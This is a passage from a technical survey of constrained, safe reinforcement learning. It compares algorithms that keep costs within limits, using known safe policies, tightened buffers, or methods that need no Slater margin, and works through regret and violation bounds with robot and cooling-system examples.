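Suppose an episode has ten steps, each costing at most 1, and the limit is 2. At the start, the learner knows nothing about the candidate policy, so the candidate's worst-case cost, w, is 10. As data accumulate, w falls toward the candidate's true cost.

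| Pessimistic cost w of the candidate | λ if the safe policy costs 1 | λ if the safe policy costs 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.889 | 0.988 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.952 |
| 2.5 | 0.333 | 0.833 |
| 2.1 | 0.091 | 0.500 |
| 2 or less | 0 | 0 |

The learner tries the candidate in one of every nine early episodes if the safe policy has a cost of 1, but in only one of every 81 if that cost is 1.9. In the second case, it still runs the safe policy half the time even after establishing that the candidate is at most 0.1 over the limit.

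The guarantee applies to the expected cost before S-OPS randomly draws which policy to run. In the first episode, even when the known safe policy has more slack, S-OPS has a one-in-nine chance of running a policy that may cost 10, five times the limit. This is not a violation under the theorem's definition. If a single episode like that would be a disaster, the designer needs a different kind of guarantee.

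### When the stated cost of the safe policy is wrong

S-OPS takes β as an input and never revises it. If the safe policy's true cost is e higher than stated, the expected cost of the mixture can exceed the limit by up to λe.

Suppose the operator enters β = 1 but the safe policy's true cost is 1.5, which is still under the limit of 2. With w = 10, S-OPS runs the safe policy with probability 0.889, and the expected cost can reach 2.44. It gets that high only if the candidate's true cost is 10, and the limit holds if the candidate's true cost is 6 or less. Later, when w has fallen to 2.5, the expected cost can exceed the limit by at most 0.17. But by then w is usually close to the candidate's true cost, so small violations become more likely.

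Overstating the cost only delays learning. If the true cost is 1 and the operator enters 1.5, the learner tries the candidate in one in 17 early episodes instead of one in nine. The original analysis of S-OPS assumed that the operator knows the cost exactly, but the later analysis by Zuo and Stradi needs only an upper bound. As they note, d may therefore be small because the cost estimates are cautious, even when the policy's actual slack is large.

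A tight upper bound on the safe policy's expected cost takes a lot of data. If an episode's cost can be anything from 0 to 10, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, implies that about 600 logged episodes are enough to set the bound 0.5 above the logged average with 95% confidence. Setting it only 0.05 above the average takes about 60,000. A policy whose true slack is 0.1 needs roughly that many episodes, so a small margin is hard to measure as well as to use.

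The learner can collect these data itself if the policy is safe. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) covers the case in which the operator knows a strictly safe policy but not its cost. The method estimates the cost conservatively and still avoids every violation. The operator therefore doesn't need to know β exactly, but must still be right that the policy's cost is below the limit.

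### What a small margin has to cost

Stradi and colleagues originally proved a regret bound for S-OPS of √T/d² when d is below 1. Zuo and Stradi improved this to √T/d without changing how the algorithm chooses policies. They start by rearranging the mixing rule:

λ(b − β) = (1 − λ)(w − b).

The slack from running the safe policy offsets the candidate's possible excess. The left side is at least λd, so the total use of the safe policy is at most 1/d times the sum of the excesses on the right, each weighted by 1 − λ, the chance that the candidate runs. Running a candidate reduces the learner's uncertainty about it, so the weighted sum grows only like √T. The earlier proof dropped these weights, which added another factor of 1/d.

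Stradi and colleagues also proved that some dependence on the margin is unavoidable. Any method whose total violation grows more slowly than √T must have regret of at least about √T/ρ on some problems. Zuo and Stradi's version of the argument compares two environments. The most rewarding action has a cost of exactly b in one and about 1/√T more in the other, a difference too small to detect reliably in T episodes.

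To be safe in the second world, the learner has to take safer, less rewarding actions with probability about 1/(ρ√T). Because it can't tell the worlds apart, it does the same in the first world, where this caution is unnecessary. Over T episodes, the wasted caution adds up to √T/ρ. For a million episodes and ρ = 0.5, the difference in cost is 0.001, and the learner plays safe 0.2% of the time, or about 2,000 times.

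This lower bound contains ρ, while the bound for S-OPS contains d, which can be much smaller than ρ, so the two bounds can differ greatly.

### Finding a safe policy with more room

MA-OPS, the algorithm that Zuo and Stradi introduced in 2026, closes this gap by first using the supplied policy to look for a better fallback. The search ignores reward and works as follows:

1. From the data so far, find the policy that could have the most slack if every uncertainty turned out favorably. Its optimistic slack is at least ρ, with high probability.
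2. If the supplied policy has at least half that much slack, keep it and stop.
3. Otherwise, calculate the new policy's slack pessimistically. If this is at least half the optimistic figure, make the new policy the fallback and stop.
4. If neither test succeeds, use the mixing rule to choose between the supplied policy and the new one. Repeat the draw each episode until the new policy runs, then update the estimates and return to step 1.

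The search ends with a fallback whose slack is at least ρ/2, and MA-OPS passes it to S-OPS for the remaining episodes. The mixing rule keeps the expected cost within the limit throughout the search, even if some of the policies it tries are unsafe.

For the warehouse that already sends its robot down the risky route on 18% of trips, the fallback with the most slack is to take the cautious route every time. This earns 0.2 per trip, compared with 0.344 under the current practice, but the learner needs it much less often.

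The search takes about 1/(dρ) episodes, and total regret is about √T/ρ + 1/(dρ). The table compares the bounds for a million episodes of a one-step problem with d = 0.01. It leaves out constants, logarithms and factors that depend on the problem's size.

| Algorithm | Regret bound | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | √T/d + 1/d² | 110,000 | 110,000 |
| S-OPS, original analysis | √T/d² | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
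| S-OPS, 2026 analysis | √T/d | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| MA-OPS | √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) | 2,200 | 11,000 |

In this example, a learner can lose at most one unit per episode, so the original bound for S-OPS is uninformative. The small input margin adds only 200 units to the bound for MA-OPS when ρ = 0.5, and 1,000 when ρ = 0.1.

Zuo and Stradi prove that no algorithm that is safe in every episode can improve on both terms by more than logarithmic and size factors. Their proof covers margins up to ρ = 1/8, so it applies to the last column but not to the ρ = 0.5 column.

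The proof of the second term again uses two worlds. In each world, one of two rewarding actions is safe with slack ρ and the other is unsafe, and the two actions swap roles between the worlds. A policy that is safe in both worlds can take these actions with total probability at most about d/ρ. Taking one of them yields about ρ² units of information, so an episode yields about (d/ρ) · ρ² = dρ units, and learning which action is safe takes about 1/(dρ) episodes.

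The size factors that the table leaves out matter a great deal in practice. With ten-step episodes, 30 states in all, two actions, and again d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5, restoring them means that the bound for MA-OPS falls below the largest possible loss only after about 120 million episodes, and the bound for S-OPS only after about 1.8 billion. Neither theorem therefore gives a useful guarantee about reward for a run of a million episodes. The safety guarantee holds from the start in both cases.

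### When nobody knows a safe policy

CV-OPS, also from Stradi and colleagues, assumes only that a strictly feasible policy exists. It sets two learning algorithms against each other. One chooses policies to reduce violations, and the other puts more weight on whichever limit those policies violate most. When the measured slack is clearly larger than the possible error, CV-OPS stops searching and builds a fallback that picks at random among the policies tried so far. It then passes the fallback to S-OPS.

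With high probability, the fallback's estimated slack is at least ρ/2, so violations can occur during the search but not afterwards. The constant ceiling on total positive violation is of order 1/ρ⁴, which, ignoring other factors, is 16 for ρ = 0.5 and 10,000 for ρ = 0.1. Stradi and colleagues say that a better subroutine could shorten the search to order 1/ρ².

A constant bound can still be very large. In a one-step problem with ρ = 0.5 and the failure parameter set to 1%, the proof bounds the search at 78 million episodes, before counting the constants of the two learning algorithms. The actual search may be much shorter, but an operator who needs a guarantee can't rely on that. If ρ is zero, the stopping test will almost certainly never succeed, and CV-OPS will keep searching without regard to reward.

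Liu and colleagues studied an intermediate case, in which the operator knows that some policy achieves a certain cost below the limit but doesn't know which one. Their second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, tightens the limit by an amount that shrinks over time and also keeps total violation below a constant. But they measure net violation, so safe episodes can offset unsafe ones.

Compared with these methods, starting from a known safe policy is valuable even if that policy has little slack. With d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the MA-OPS search takes about 1,000 episodes, ignoring constants, and never breaks the limit.

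### Slack of the safe policy and slack of the best action

The margins d and ρ describe cautious policies. Some papers instead assume a margin for the best action, which is often a stronger assumption. The warehouse robot's cautious route has a slack of 0.10, but its best policy uses the whole allowance and has no slack. If the limit were 0.60, the best policy would be to take the risky route every time, with a slack of 0.10.

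Zuo and Stradi contrast two results for linear bandits, where a list of features describes each action and unknown weights turn those features into a reward and a cost. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019) require each individual action to respect the limit, and they obtain better regret bounds when the best action has a known positive slack. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2021) limit the expected cost of a random choice among actions. Their regret bound is √T/d, where d is the slack of the known safe policy.

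Slack at the best action helps because once the learner's error bars are narrower than that slack, even a pessimistic estimate of the action's cost is within the limit, and the learner can stop being cautious. If the best action lies exactly on the limit, the pessimistic estimate stays slightly too high however much data the learner has. The two-worlds argument for the √T/ρ bound relies on this case.

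When the limit applies to the expected cost of a random choice, slack at the best policy means that the limit doesn't reduce the achievable reward. If a policy above the limit earned more, the learner could mix in a little of it, stay within the limit and increase its reward. Assuming slack at the best action therefore excludes the cases in which safety and reward conflict. A known safe policy with slack can exist even when they do.

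The safe policy's reward also matters. According to Zuo and Stradi, a 2025 paper by Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett proves a lower bound that includes the term (1 − r)/d², where r is the safe policy's average reward on a scale from 0 to 1. At d = 0.01, this term is 5,000 for a policy that earns 0.5 and 500 for one that earns 0.95. This fits experiments by Bura and colleagues, in which regret was lower with less conservative safe policies.

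### Whether doing nothing is safe

Stradi and colleagues defend their assumption by pointing to a "do-nothing" policy, which exists in two of the applications they mention. A program that bids in advertising auctions can stop bidding, which leaves its whole budget as slack. A recommender system can avoid offensive recommendations by recommending nothing. But their other example is a self-driving car, which can't safely stop just anywhere.

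The theorems don't require the safe policy to take over partway through an episode, because S-OPS chooses between its two policies before the episode begins and follows the chosen one to the end. A policy that keeps a car in the depot therefore satisfies the assumption. Doing nothing is a reasonable safe policy for any task that the operator can decline to start, as long as the limit leaves some slack.

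In many control problems, doing nothing can cause harm. A patient is already ill, a power grid is already carrying a load, and a chemical process is already producing heat. Suppose a cooling system runs in ten-hour shifts. The cost is the number of hours above a safe temperature, the limit is 2, and leaving the cooling off results in an average of 6. An operator who assumed that doing nothing was harmless would set β = 0, and S-OPS would leave the cooling off in 80% of the early shifts. The expected cost would be at least 4.8 hours per shift, even if the candidate policy never let the temperature exceed the safe level, and it could reach 6.8.

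The circle problem that Bura and colleagues used is a small example of the same kind, because staying put is the only action that incurs a cost. A safe policy must move on in at least half of the steps on average.

Li and colleagues give a better defence of the assumption. Their example of a safe policy for driving is a cautious rule-based controller that prioritises avoiding collisions and keeps to strict speed limits. Such a controller acts all the time. Systems already in operation usually have a similar controller, whose records may provide a bound on its cost.

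An existing controller may have little slack, however, because operators often run equipment close to its limits to get more out of it. If the cooling system's current controller averages 1.9 hours, S-OPS can try a new policy in only one early shift out of 81. MA-OPS helps if another policy would keep the system much cooler. If the best cooling policy averages 1.8 hours, ρ is only 0.2, and no search can find a policy with more slack.

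Inaction can also look safe because the safety constraint doesn't count the harm inaction causes. An ambulance service that sends no vehicles causes no collisions, and a language model that refuses every request produces no harmful answers. If the ambulance service adds a limit on late arrivals, sending no vehicles violates that limit. The service then needs a policy with slack under both the collision limit and the late-arrival limit, and it may not have one.

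## Training against a limit stricter than the real one

A designer who has no safe policy to start from can train against a limit stricter than the real one. Training then aims for a cost of at most b − κ, where b is the real limit and κ is a buffer, so an error smaller than κ does not violate the real limit. Vaswani and colleagues tightened the limit this way for their simulator. The buffer uses up some of the existing slack, so a policy with slack ρ under the real limit has only ρ − κ under the stricter one.

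### Fitting the errors inside the buffer

Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, showed that a buffer can remove violations without a large increase in training. By their account, the best earlier method with zero violation needed a number of samples that grew as 1/ε⁵, where ε is the permitted loss of reward. With their method, the number grows as 1/ε². At ε = 0.01, that is a million times fewer samples, ignoring constant factors.

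Their algorithm works directly on the occupancy measure, the table of visit frequencies that describes a policy. It repeats three operations for T steps:

1. Draw a state and an action, mostly in proportion to the current table but with a small chance of any pair, and ask the simulator for the next state.
2. Adjust the price on each limit according to whether the estimated cost is above or below b − κ, keeping the total of these prices at or below 4/ρ. A separate set of prices penalises tables that no real policy could produce.
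3. Move weight in the table toward the pairs that score well at the current prices.

The algorithm then averages the T tables and derives one policy from the average. That policy randomises each action, so nobody has to draw a single policy from a mixture and use it permanently.

Bai and colleagues rescale rewards and costs so that total reward lies between 0 and 1. For a small target error ε, they use a number of steps proportional to 1/(ρ²ε²), and their formula then gives a buffer of κ = 2ερ. The buffer has to cover two errors. Because training stops early, the averaged table's cost may exceed the tightened limit by up to ερ. The averaged table may also not match any policy exactly, so the cost of the policy read off it may be up to ερ higher than the table indicates. These errors total at most 2ερ, so the policy's cost is at most b.

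The guarantee applies to the average cost over training runs, so it is weaker than the high-probability guarantee of Vaswani and colleagues. If half the runs gave the warehouse robot a cost of 0.07 and the other half gave 0.13, the average would be 0.10 and the theorem would hold. But a company that trained only once would have a 50% chance of installing a robot that breaks the limit.

Bai and colleagues tested the method on a queue that holds up to five customers, with one limit on the service rate and one on the flow of arrivals. They assumed a margin of 0.2 and averaged 200 runs of 100,000 steps. Both constraints held comfortably with the buffer, and the reward was similar with or without it.

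The buffer in this test was much smaller than the proof requires. The formula for the buffer, κ, contains an unspecified constant, which Bai and colleagues set to 0.02, giving a κ of about 0.0075. The constants in their convergence proof add up to more than 1,000. A constant of that size would give a buffer of more than 300, but no policy in the theory can have a slack above 1. The experiment is evidence that modest buffers can work, but the theorem doesn't cover the one it used.

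A table of every state and action is impractical for large problems. In *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Ying, Guo and colleagues (2022) instead adjust the parameters of a policy, such as a neural network. With their basic method, the reward shortfall and the violation both shrink like T^(−1/3) after T iterations. Adding a pessimistic term to the constraint eliminates the violation, and the shortfall still shrinks at the same rate. They too assume a margin and use it to set the range of the multiplier.

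### The price of a buffer

A buffer costs reward, and a short argument bounds how much. Take the best policy under the real limit, which has a cost of at most b, and the policy with the most slack, which has a cost of b − ρ. Use the cautious policy with probability w and the best policy otherwise. The expected cost is then at most

(1 − w)b + w(b − ρ) = b − wρ.

Setting w = κ/ρ makes this equal b − κ, so the mixture meets the tightened limit. Its reward falls short of the best by κ/ρ times the gap between the two policies' rewards. The best policy under the tightened limit does at least as well as this mixture, so the buffer reduces the best achievable reward by at most the same amount.

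The table shows the effect of a 0.01 buffer on the two robots from the first section. One chooses between two routes under a limit of 0.10, and the other chooses a speed x with reward x and cost x².

| Margin ρ | Bound κ/ρ | Best reward with two routes, before and after | Best reward when choosing a speed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.360 → 0.344 | 0.316 → 0.300 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 0.238 → 0.219 | 0.141 → 0.100 |
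| 0.012 | 83% | 0.223 → 0.204 | 0.110 → 0.045 |
| 0.009 | – | no policy qualifies | no policy qualifies |

The fraction κ/ρ alone isn't enough to tell how much reward is lost. With two routes, the bound is exact in the first three rows, but the absolute loss rises only from 0.016 to 0.019. A robot with little margin gains little from the risky route, so losing 83% of that gain is not much worse than losing 10% of a large one. When the robot chooses its speed, the multiplier grows as the margin shrinks, and the loss rises from 0.016 to 0.065.

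The last row fails differently because κ exceeds ρ, so even the most cautious policy breaks the tightened limit while respecting the real one. Designers need to keep κ well below ρ, since the bound on the multiplier is 1/(ρ − κ), which grows rapidly as κ approaches ρ. Bai and colleagues require κ ≤ ρ/2, which keeps this bound at or below 2/ρ and explains why they cap the multiplier at 4/ρ, twice that value.

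The delivery robot that could only just meet its collision and lateness limits together has no room for a buffer on both, however small.

### When the operator misjudges the margin

Bai and colleagues' algorithm takes the margin as an input. Suppose an operator enters a margin of 0.10 and asks for ε = 0.05, which makes κ 0.01. If the true margin is 0.10, the loss from the buffer is at most 10% of the gap, as guaranteed. If the true margin is 0.012, the loss can reach 83% of the gap, and if it is 0.009, the tightened problem has no solution.

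Training on an impossible problem can still produce a safe policy. In the two-route example with ρ = 0.009, the cautious route has a cost of 0.091, which is above the tightened limit of 0.09, so the multiplier climbs to its cap and the robot takes the cautious route every time. This stays within the real limit of 0.10 but gives up all the reward available from the risky route. An operator might notice the multiplier stuck at its cap, but the same thing would happen if every policy broke the real limit.

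Overestimating the margin can also set the cap too low, as in the first section. For the robot that chooses its speed, a limit of 0.0001 makes ρ 0.0001 and the true multiplier 50. An operator who enters 0.1 for ρ caps the multiplier at 40. At that multiplier, the best speed is 1/80, which has a cost of about 0.00016, more than 50% above the limit. A larger buffer wouldn't help, because once the multiplier reaches its cap, the robot's speed depends only on the multiplier, not on the limit.

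Underestimating the margin is again safe but lengthens training. If the true margin is 0.10 and the operator enters 0.01, the buffer shrinks to 0.001 and the required number of steps rises a hundredfold. An operator with unlimited simulation should therefore guess low, but one with limited samples has a reason to guess high, which can void the guarantee.

### Shrinking the buffer during training

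A fixed buffer suits a system that finishes training before anyone uses it. But if a system learns while in use, a fixed buffer would lower its reward in every episode, so its regret could grow in proportion to the number of episodes. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) presents an algorithm called FlexDOME, which avoids this by starting with a large buffer and reducing it as the learner's estimates improve.

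Liu and colleagues measure net violation, so their shrinking buffer only has to exceed the errors in total. Zuo and colleagues bound positive violation, so their buffer has to exceed the error in each episode, at least from some point on.

That requirement determines how fast the buffer can shrink. The proof splits the error in episode t into four parts. The effect of the starting policy shrinks like t^(−1/2), the error from taking finite steps like t^(−1/3), and the error from not knowing the environment only like t^(−1/6).

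The fourth part comes from a regularising term that FlexDOME adds to stop the policy and the multiplier from oscillating, as they did in the warehouse loop. This term rewards randomness in the policy and penalises large multipliers. It also moves the solution slightly away from the true one, by an amount that shrinks like t^(−1/6).

The buffer shrinks at the rate of the slowest of these errors, t^(−1/6) apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving it takes about 64 times as many episodes. Once the buffer exceeds the combined error, violations stop. Total positive violation therefore has a bound that doesn't grow with the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors.

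Training against the stricter limit leads to regret of about T^(5/6) over T episodes, because the loss in episode t is about t^(−1/6). For a million episodes, regret is roughly 100,000 units before constants, compared with 1,000 for methods with √T regret. Zuo and colleagues count only shortfalls in reward, so an episode that earns extra by breaking the limit can't offset a poor one. They also say that changing the decay rates alone can't reduce the regret to √T in this framework.

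FlexDOME seems to compare better with methods that also guarantee both a good final policy and a good average. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* gives a bound of T^0.93 on both regret and positive violation, or about 380,000 units each after a million episodes. FlexDOME has a lower regret bound, and it caps the violation instead of letting it grow with the number of episodes.

Zuo and colleagues prove that the final policy doesn't break the limit and that its reward is within a multiple of ε of the best, after a number of episodes that grows slightly faster than 1/ε⁴. The proof assumes that the learner already knows the environment, so it shows that the optimisation converges but doesn't account for the errors of learning from data.

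### How large the margin has to be for FlexDOME

Zuo and colleagues assume that a strictly feasible policy exists and describe it as unknown. Their algorithm needs the size of the margin, ρ, but not the policy itself. It caps each multiplier at 4H/ρ, where H is the number of steps in an episode, and ρ also appears in the formula for the buffer.

The early buffer may also be larger than the margin, which makes the tightened problem impossible. The proof therefore assumes the largest possible violation in every episode until the buffer falls to ρ/2, and this opening period accounts for much of the constant ceiling. By the formula for the buffer, the period's length grows roughly as 1/ρ⁹ when the margin is small, so halving the margin makes it about 500 times longer.

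The paper's test problem has 20 states, five actions and five steps per episode. The constraint requires a safety score to stay above half of its highest attainable value, so the margin ρ is the other half. Because the total score can't exceed 5, ρ is at most 2.5.

Even with ρ = 2.5, the formula gives a buffer of about 4,900 at the last of the 80,000 episodes. The buffer would take about 2 × 10²⁷ episodes to fall to half the margin. As the theorem states, the ceiling on violation doesn't grow with training, but in this problem it is far above any violation that could occur in a feasible run.

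Zuo and colleagues therefore multiplied the buffer by 0.00001 in their experiments, reducing it to about 0.26 at the start and 0.05 at the end if ρ is 2.5. They also cut the bonus for exploring uncertain actions to a thousandth of its theoretical size. Over five runs with a noisy limit, FlexDOME kept violations close to zero in each episode, while a plain primal-dual method and a 2024 algorithm by Kitamura and colleagues oscillated and kept accumulating violations. With a fixed limit, FlexDOME was again safer but had slightly higher regret than the 2024 algorithm. Removing the regularising term brought back severe oscillations.

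The full-size buffer would have made learning pointless here because it sets an impossible safety target. The multiplier would stay at its cap, and training would push toward the safest policy. That policy also has the lowest reward, since each step's safety score is one minus its reward and the total safety score and total reward always add up to 5. The scaled buffer gives up much less reward. Each unit of buffer lowers reward by one unit, so the loss is about 0.05 per episode by the end.

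These results support the idea of a shrinking buffer more than they support the particular theorem. Zuo and colleagues chose the buffer's scale by trial, finding that larger buffers reduced violations further but raised regret. Someone learning on a real system would have to find the right scale without causing the violations that such trials involve. The test also used a generous margin, half of the best possible score, so it provides little evidence about problems where ρ is small.

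### When the cost function changes during training

So far the definition of harm has stayed fixed, but in some systems it changes while the policy trains, for example because designers keep refining a cost model from human judgements. Suppose the warehouse starts counting near misses as collisions, and the cautious route's cost rises from 0 to 0.095. The margin falls from 0.10 to 0.005, and a buffer of 0.01, which used to reduce the gap by a tenth, now makes the problem impossible to solve.

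*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) studies training with two levels. The lower level trains a policy under the current limit, and the upper level then adjusts the reward and cost functions based on the result. One intended use is fitting reward and cost models to human preferences.

An ordinary Slater condition covers one cost function. Saxena and Aggarwal need a margin for every cost function the upper level might choose, though a different policy may provide it each time. This requirement, which they call a uniform Slater condition, lets them use one multiplier cap throughout, based on the smallest possible margin.

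They also show one way to guarantee it. Start from a baseline cost function and let the upper level change the cost of any single step by at most δ. With a discount factor γ, the change in a policy's total cost is at most

δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ).

A policy whose slack under the baseline is at least ρ + δ/(1 − γ) then keeps a slack of at least ρ whatever the upper level does. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the extra slack δ/(1 − γ) is 1.0.

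With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the cost of each step changes the total cost by 1, because the discounted sum is equivalent to 100 steps. If harm is rare, the limit is also small relative to the per-step cost range of 0 to 1. For example, a limit of 2 on total cost allows an average of only 0.02 per step. A policy with a total cost of 1.2 is 0.8 below that limit, but an increase of 0.01 per step would put it over the limit, at 2.2.

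The calculation assumes that every shift goes in the same direction. Independent errors of 0.01 with random signs would mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 0.07. But a cost model's errors depend on the state and action, so a policy that keeps returning to the same situations repeats the same error. If the model slightly understates the harm of a routine action, those errors can add up to the full 1.0.

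Allowing for shifts in the cost function also raises the cap on the multiplier. When γ = 0.99 and per-step rewards are at most 1 in size, Saxena and Aggarwal's cap is at least 400 divided by the guaranteed margin. If the cost function never changed, the cap could be as low as about 360 for a policy with a baseline slack of 1.1. Allowing for shifts of 0.01 reduces the guaranteed margin to 0.1, which raises the minimum cap to 4,000.

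The guarantee still permits a small expected violation, and part of it may remain no matter how long training runs if the policy class is too limited. A designer who wants to remove the violation with a buffer has to take that buffer from the remaining 0.1.

Designers can enforce a bound on δ by passing the adjustable part of the cost through a function with a limited range, such as a sigmoid. Saxena and Aggarwal present this as a natural construction, and the bound holds whatever values the upper level tries. But it restricts what the cost model can learn. If δ is 0.01, the baseline must already be within 0.01 of the right cost for every state and action. If the designers are less sure and allow δ = 0.2, the extra slack rises to 20, ten times the limit in the example above.

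## Algorithms that do not need a margin

Buffers and safe starting policies both use up slack, so neither helps when even the most cautious policy can only just meet the limit. Some algorithms can still learn in that case. They allow violations during training but keep the total growing more slowly than the number of episodes. A few need no margin for any of their guarantees. Others also work without one, but their better guarantees hold only when the margin is large.

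### A condition that depends on the length of training

Germano, Stradi and colleagues (2024), in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints*, cover two situations with one algorithm. In one, each episode's costs come from a fixed distribution. In the other, costs can change arbitrarily between episodes. The operator doesn't have to know which situation applies, or how large the margin is. With a fixed distribution, regret and net violation both grow like √T, provided that

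ρ ≥ T^(−1/8) · L · √(20m).

Here T is the number of episodes, L the number of steps in each, and m the number of limits. The paper's introduction calls this a "suitably-defined Slater-like condition", which gives little idea of how demanding it is. Each step's cost lies between −1 and 1, and the limit on the total is zero, so ρ can't exceed L. It reaches L only if some policy has a cost of −1 at every step.

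With one limit, even that largest possible margin fails the condition until training has run for 160,000 episodes. The required margin shrinks only with the eighth root of the number of episodes, so after 100 million episodes it is still about 45% of the maximum. The warehouse robot, which makes one-step trips with a margin of 0.10, would need 16 trillion trips. With five limits, no problem can meet the condition before 100 million episodes.

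The algorithm also has to see the rewards and costs of every state and action after each episode, including those it never visited. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement, but its condition has √(112m) in place of √(20m).

| Margin, as a share of its maximum | Episodes needed if the learner sees all costs | Episodes needed if it sees only the costs it incurs |
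|---|---|---|
| 100% | 160,000 | 157 million |
| 50% | 41 million | 40 billion |
| 10% | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |

The condition arises because the algorithm of Germano and colleagues caps each multiplier at T^(1/4). They prove that a margin of ρ keeps the sum of the multipliers below 20mL²/ρ², and the condition requires this bound to be no larger than the cap. If the condition fails, a multiplier may get stuck at the cap, and the bounds on regret and violation weaken to T^(3/4). For a million episodes, that is about 32,000 units instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

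The cap on the penalty trades regret against constraint violation. A cap of C can widen the range of the learner's objective by a factor of C, which raises regret to about C√T. But without a margin, breaking the limit might gain about one extra unit of reward per episode, and a penalty of C per unit of violation then limits total violation only to about T/C. Setting C to T^(1/4) makes both quantities about T^(3/4).

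The stronger bound is also looser than "√T" suggests, because it includes the factor 20mL²/ρ². After 100 million episodes with one limit, √T is 10,000, but the bound is 200,000 at the largest possible margin and about a million at 45% of that margin, where it is no better than T^(3/4). Germano and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and point out that other primal-dual papers treat ρ as a constant and leave it out of the headline rate, even though their bounds can exceed T when ρ is small.

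Working without being given the margin is still an achievement when costs can change. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli (2024), in *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization*, give an example with three actions. One is always safe but gives no reward. The other two alternate in giving a reward, within the limit, for the first two thirds of the run. In the last third, both give no reward and break the limit every time.

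A learner that switches between the two actions at the right moment earns twice as much as any single action would have. Regret compares only the totals, so a learner with this lead can choose badly in the last third and still have low regret, while violations can grow in proportion to T. Both papers avoid the problem by using learning rules whose regret stays small over every stretch of the run.

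### Keeping every policy that might be safe

WC-OPS, an algorithm that Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, has no multiplier, so there is nothing to cap. In each episode it does the following:

1. Run the current policy and record the states, actions, rewards and costs along the way.
2. Average the observed costs of each action in each state, and subtract an error bar that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of visits.
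3. Keep every occupancy measure that fits some plausible set of transition probabilities and meets the limits under these reduced costs.
4. Move from the current occupancy measure toward higher reward, taking a small step and staying inside the set.

With high probability, the reduced costs never exceed the true costs, so the set includes every policy whose true costs are within the limits. The best permitted policy is therefore available even if no policy has slack. OptPess-LP and S-OPS need slack because they add the error bar instead of subtracting it.

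Suppose the warehouse robot's cautious route costs exactly 0.10, the limit, so ρ is zero. If the estimates are right and each has an error bar of 0.04, the cautious route appears to cost 0.06 and the risky one 0.46. WC-OPS may then take the risky route on up to 10% of trips, for a true cost of up to 0.14. Once the error bar shrinks to 0.004, it may do so on at most 1% of trips, for a true cost of up to 0.104. The largest excess equals the error bar here, and would be twice that if the estimates were too low by the full error bar. Error bars that shrink like 1/√t add up to about √T, which gives the violation bound.

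Stradi and colleagues prove that regret and positive violation both grow like √T when costs come from a fixed distribution, and neither bound contains ρ. Rewards may change arbitrarily. The bounds do have large constants, which the paper states in full. For ten-step episodes with 30 states, two actions and one limit, the bound on positive violation drops below the worst possible total only after about 34 million episodes. The regret bound takes about 24 billion. (These figures allow each bound a failure probability of at most 3%.)

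The approach comes from bandit problems, which have no states. *Beyond Primal-Dual Methods in Bandits with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) combines a moving set of possibly safe strategies with an ordinary learning rule, and obtains √T regret without assuming Slater's condition. According to the paper, primal-dual methods needed slack to achieve regret below T^(3/4).

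The experiments with WC-OPS used small synthetic problems and about ten runs each. They compared it with two algorithms from Efroni and colleagues: OptCMDP, which solves a linear program in every episode, and a primal-dual method. With rewards and costs from fixed distributions, WC-OPS had similar regret to OptCMDP and lower regret than the primal-dual method. It also had much less violation than both in the main experiment, but in another all three had about the same violation. When rewards changed arbitrarily, WC-OPS had lower regret than OptCMDP and similar violation. These results support the claim that WC-OPS is competitive on small problems, but the experiments didn't vary the margin ρ, so they don't show how the gap between the methods changes as ρ approaches zero.

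### Stabilising the multiplier without slack

*Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026) keeps the multiplier but changes how it is updated. Its setting also has no states. In each round, the learner picks a point from a convex set, such as a way of dividing a budget, and then sees that round's loss and cost functions. The losses can change arbitrarily between rounds. In the main case, the cost functions come from a fixed distribution, and the benchmark is the best fixed point whose expected cost is within the limit.

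Primal-dual methods base the multiplier on a running total of past violations, and slack keeps that total small. Suppose the warehouse robot always takes the cautious route. The total rises by 0.90 after each collision and falls by 0.10 after each safe trip, but never goes below zero. If the chance of a collision is 0.09, the total falls on average and stays around four. If the chance is 0.10, there is no slack, and the total no longer falls on average. It drifts at random and is typically in the hundreds after a million trips, even though the robot has behaved as safely as it can. A multiplier based on that total would far outweigh the reward.

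Yu and colleagues subtract a further amount, Rₜ, in every round:

Qₜ₊₁ = Qₜ + gₜ(xₜ) − Rₜ,

where Q is the running total and gₜ(xₜ) is the round's cost minus the limit. The multiplier grows exponentially with Q. The regulariser Rₜ is largest when the current multiplier is high compared with earlier ones, so it holds Q down when slack would otherwise have done so. In the regret proof, it cancels a term that depends on the size of all past multipliers.

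The drawback is that whatever Rₜ removes from Q is real violation that no longer affects the multiplier. Total violation equals the final value of Q plus everything removed. If Rₜ were too large, the multiplier would stay low while violations accumulated. Yu and colleagues choose Rₜ so that the amounts removed add up to about √T log T.

| Losses | Costs | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | from a fixed distribution | √T | √T log T, net |
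| Strongly convex | from a fixed distribution | log T | √T log T, net |
| Convex | arbitrary | √T | √T log T, positive |
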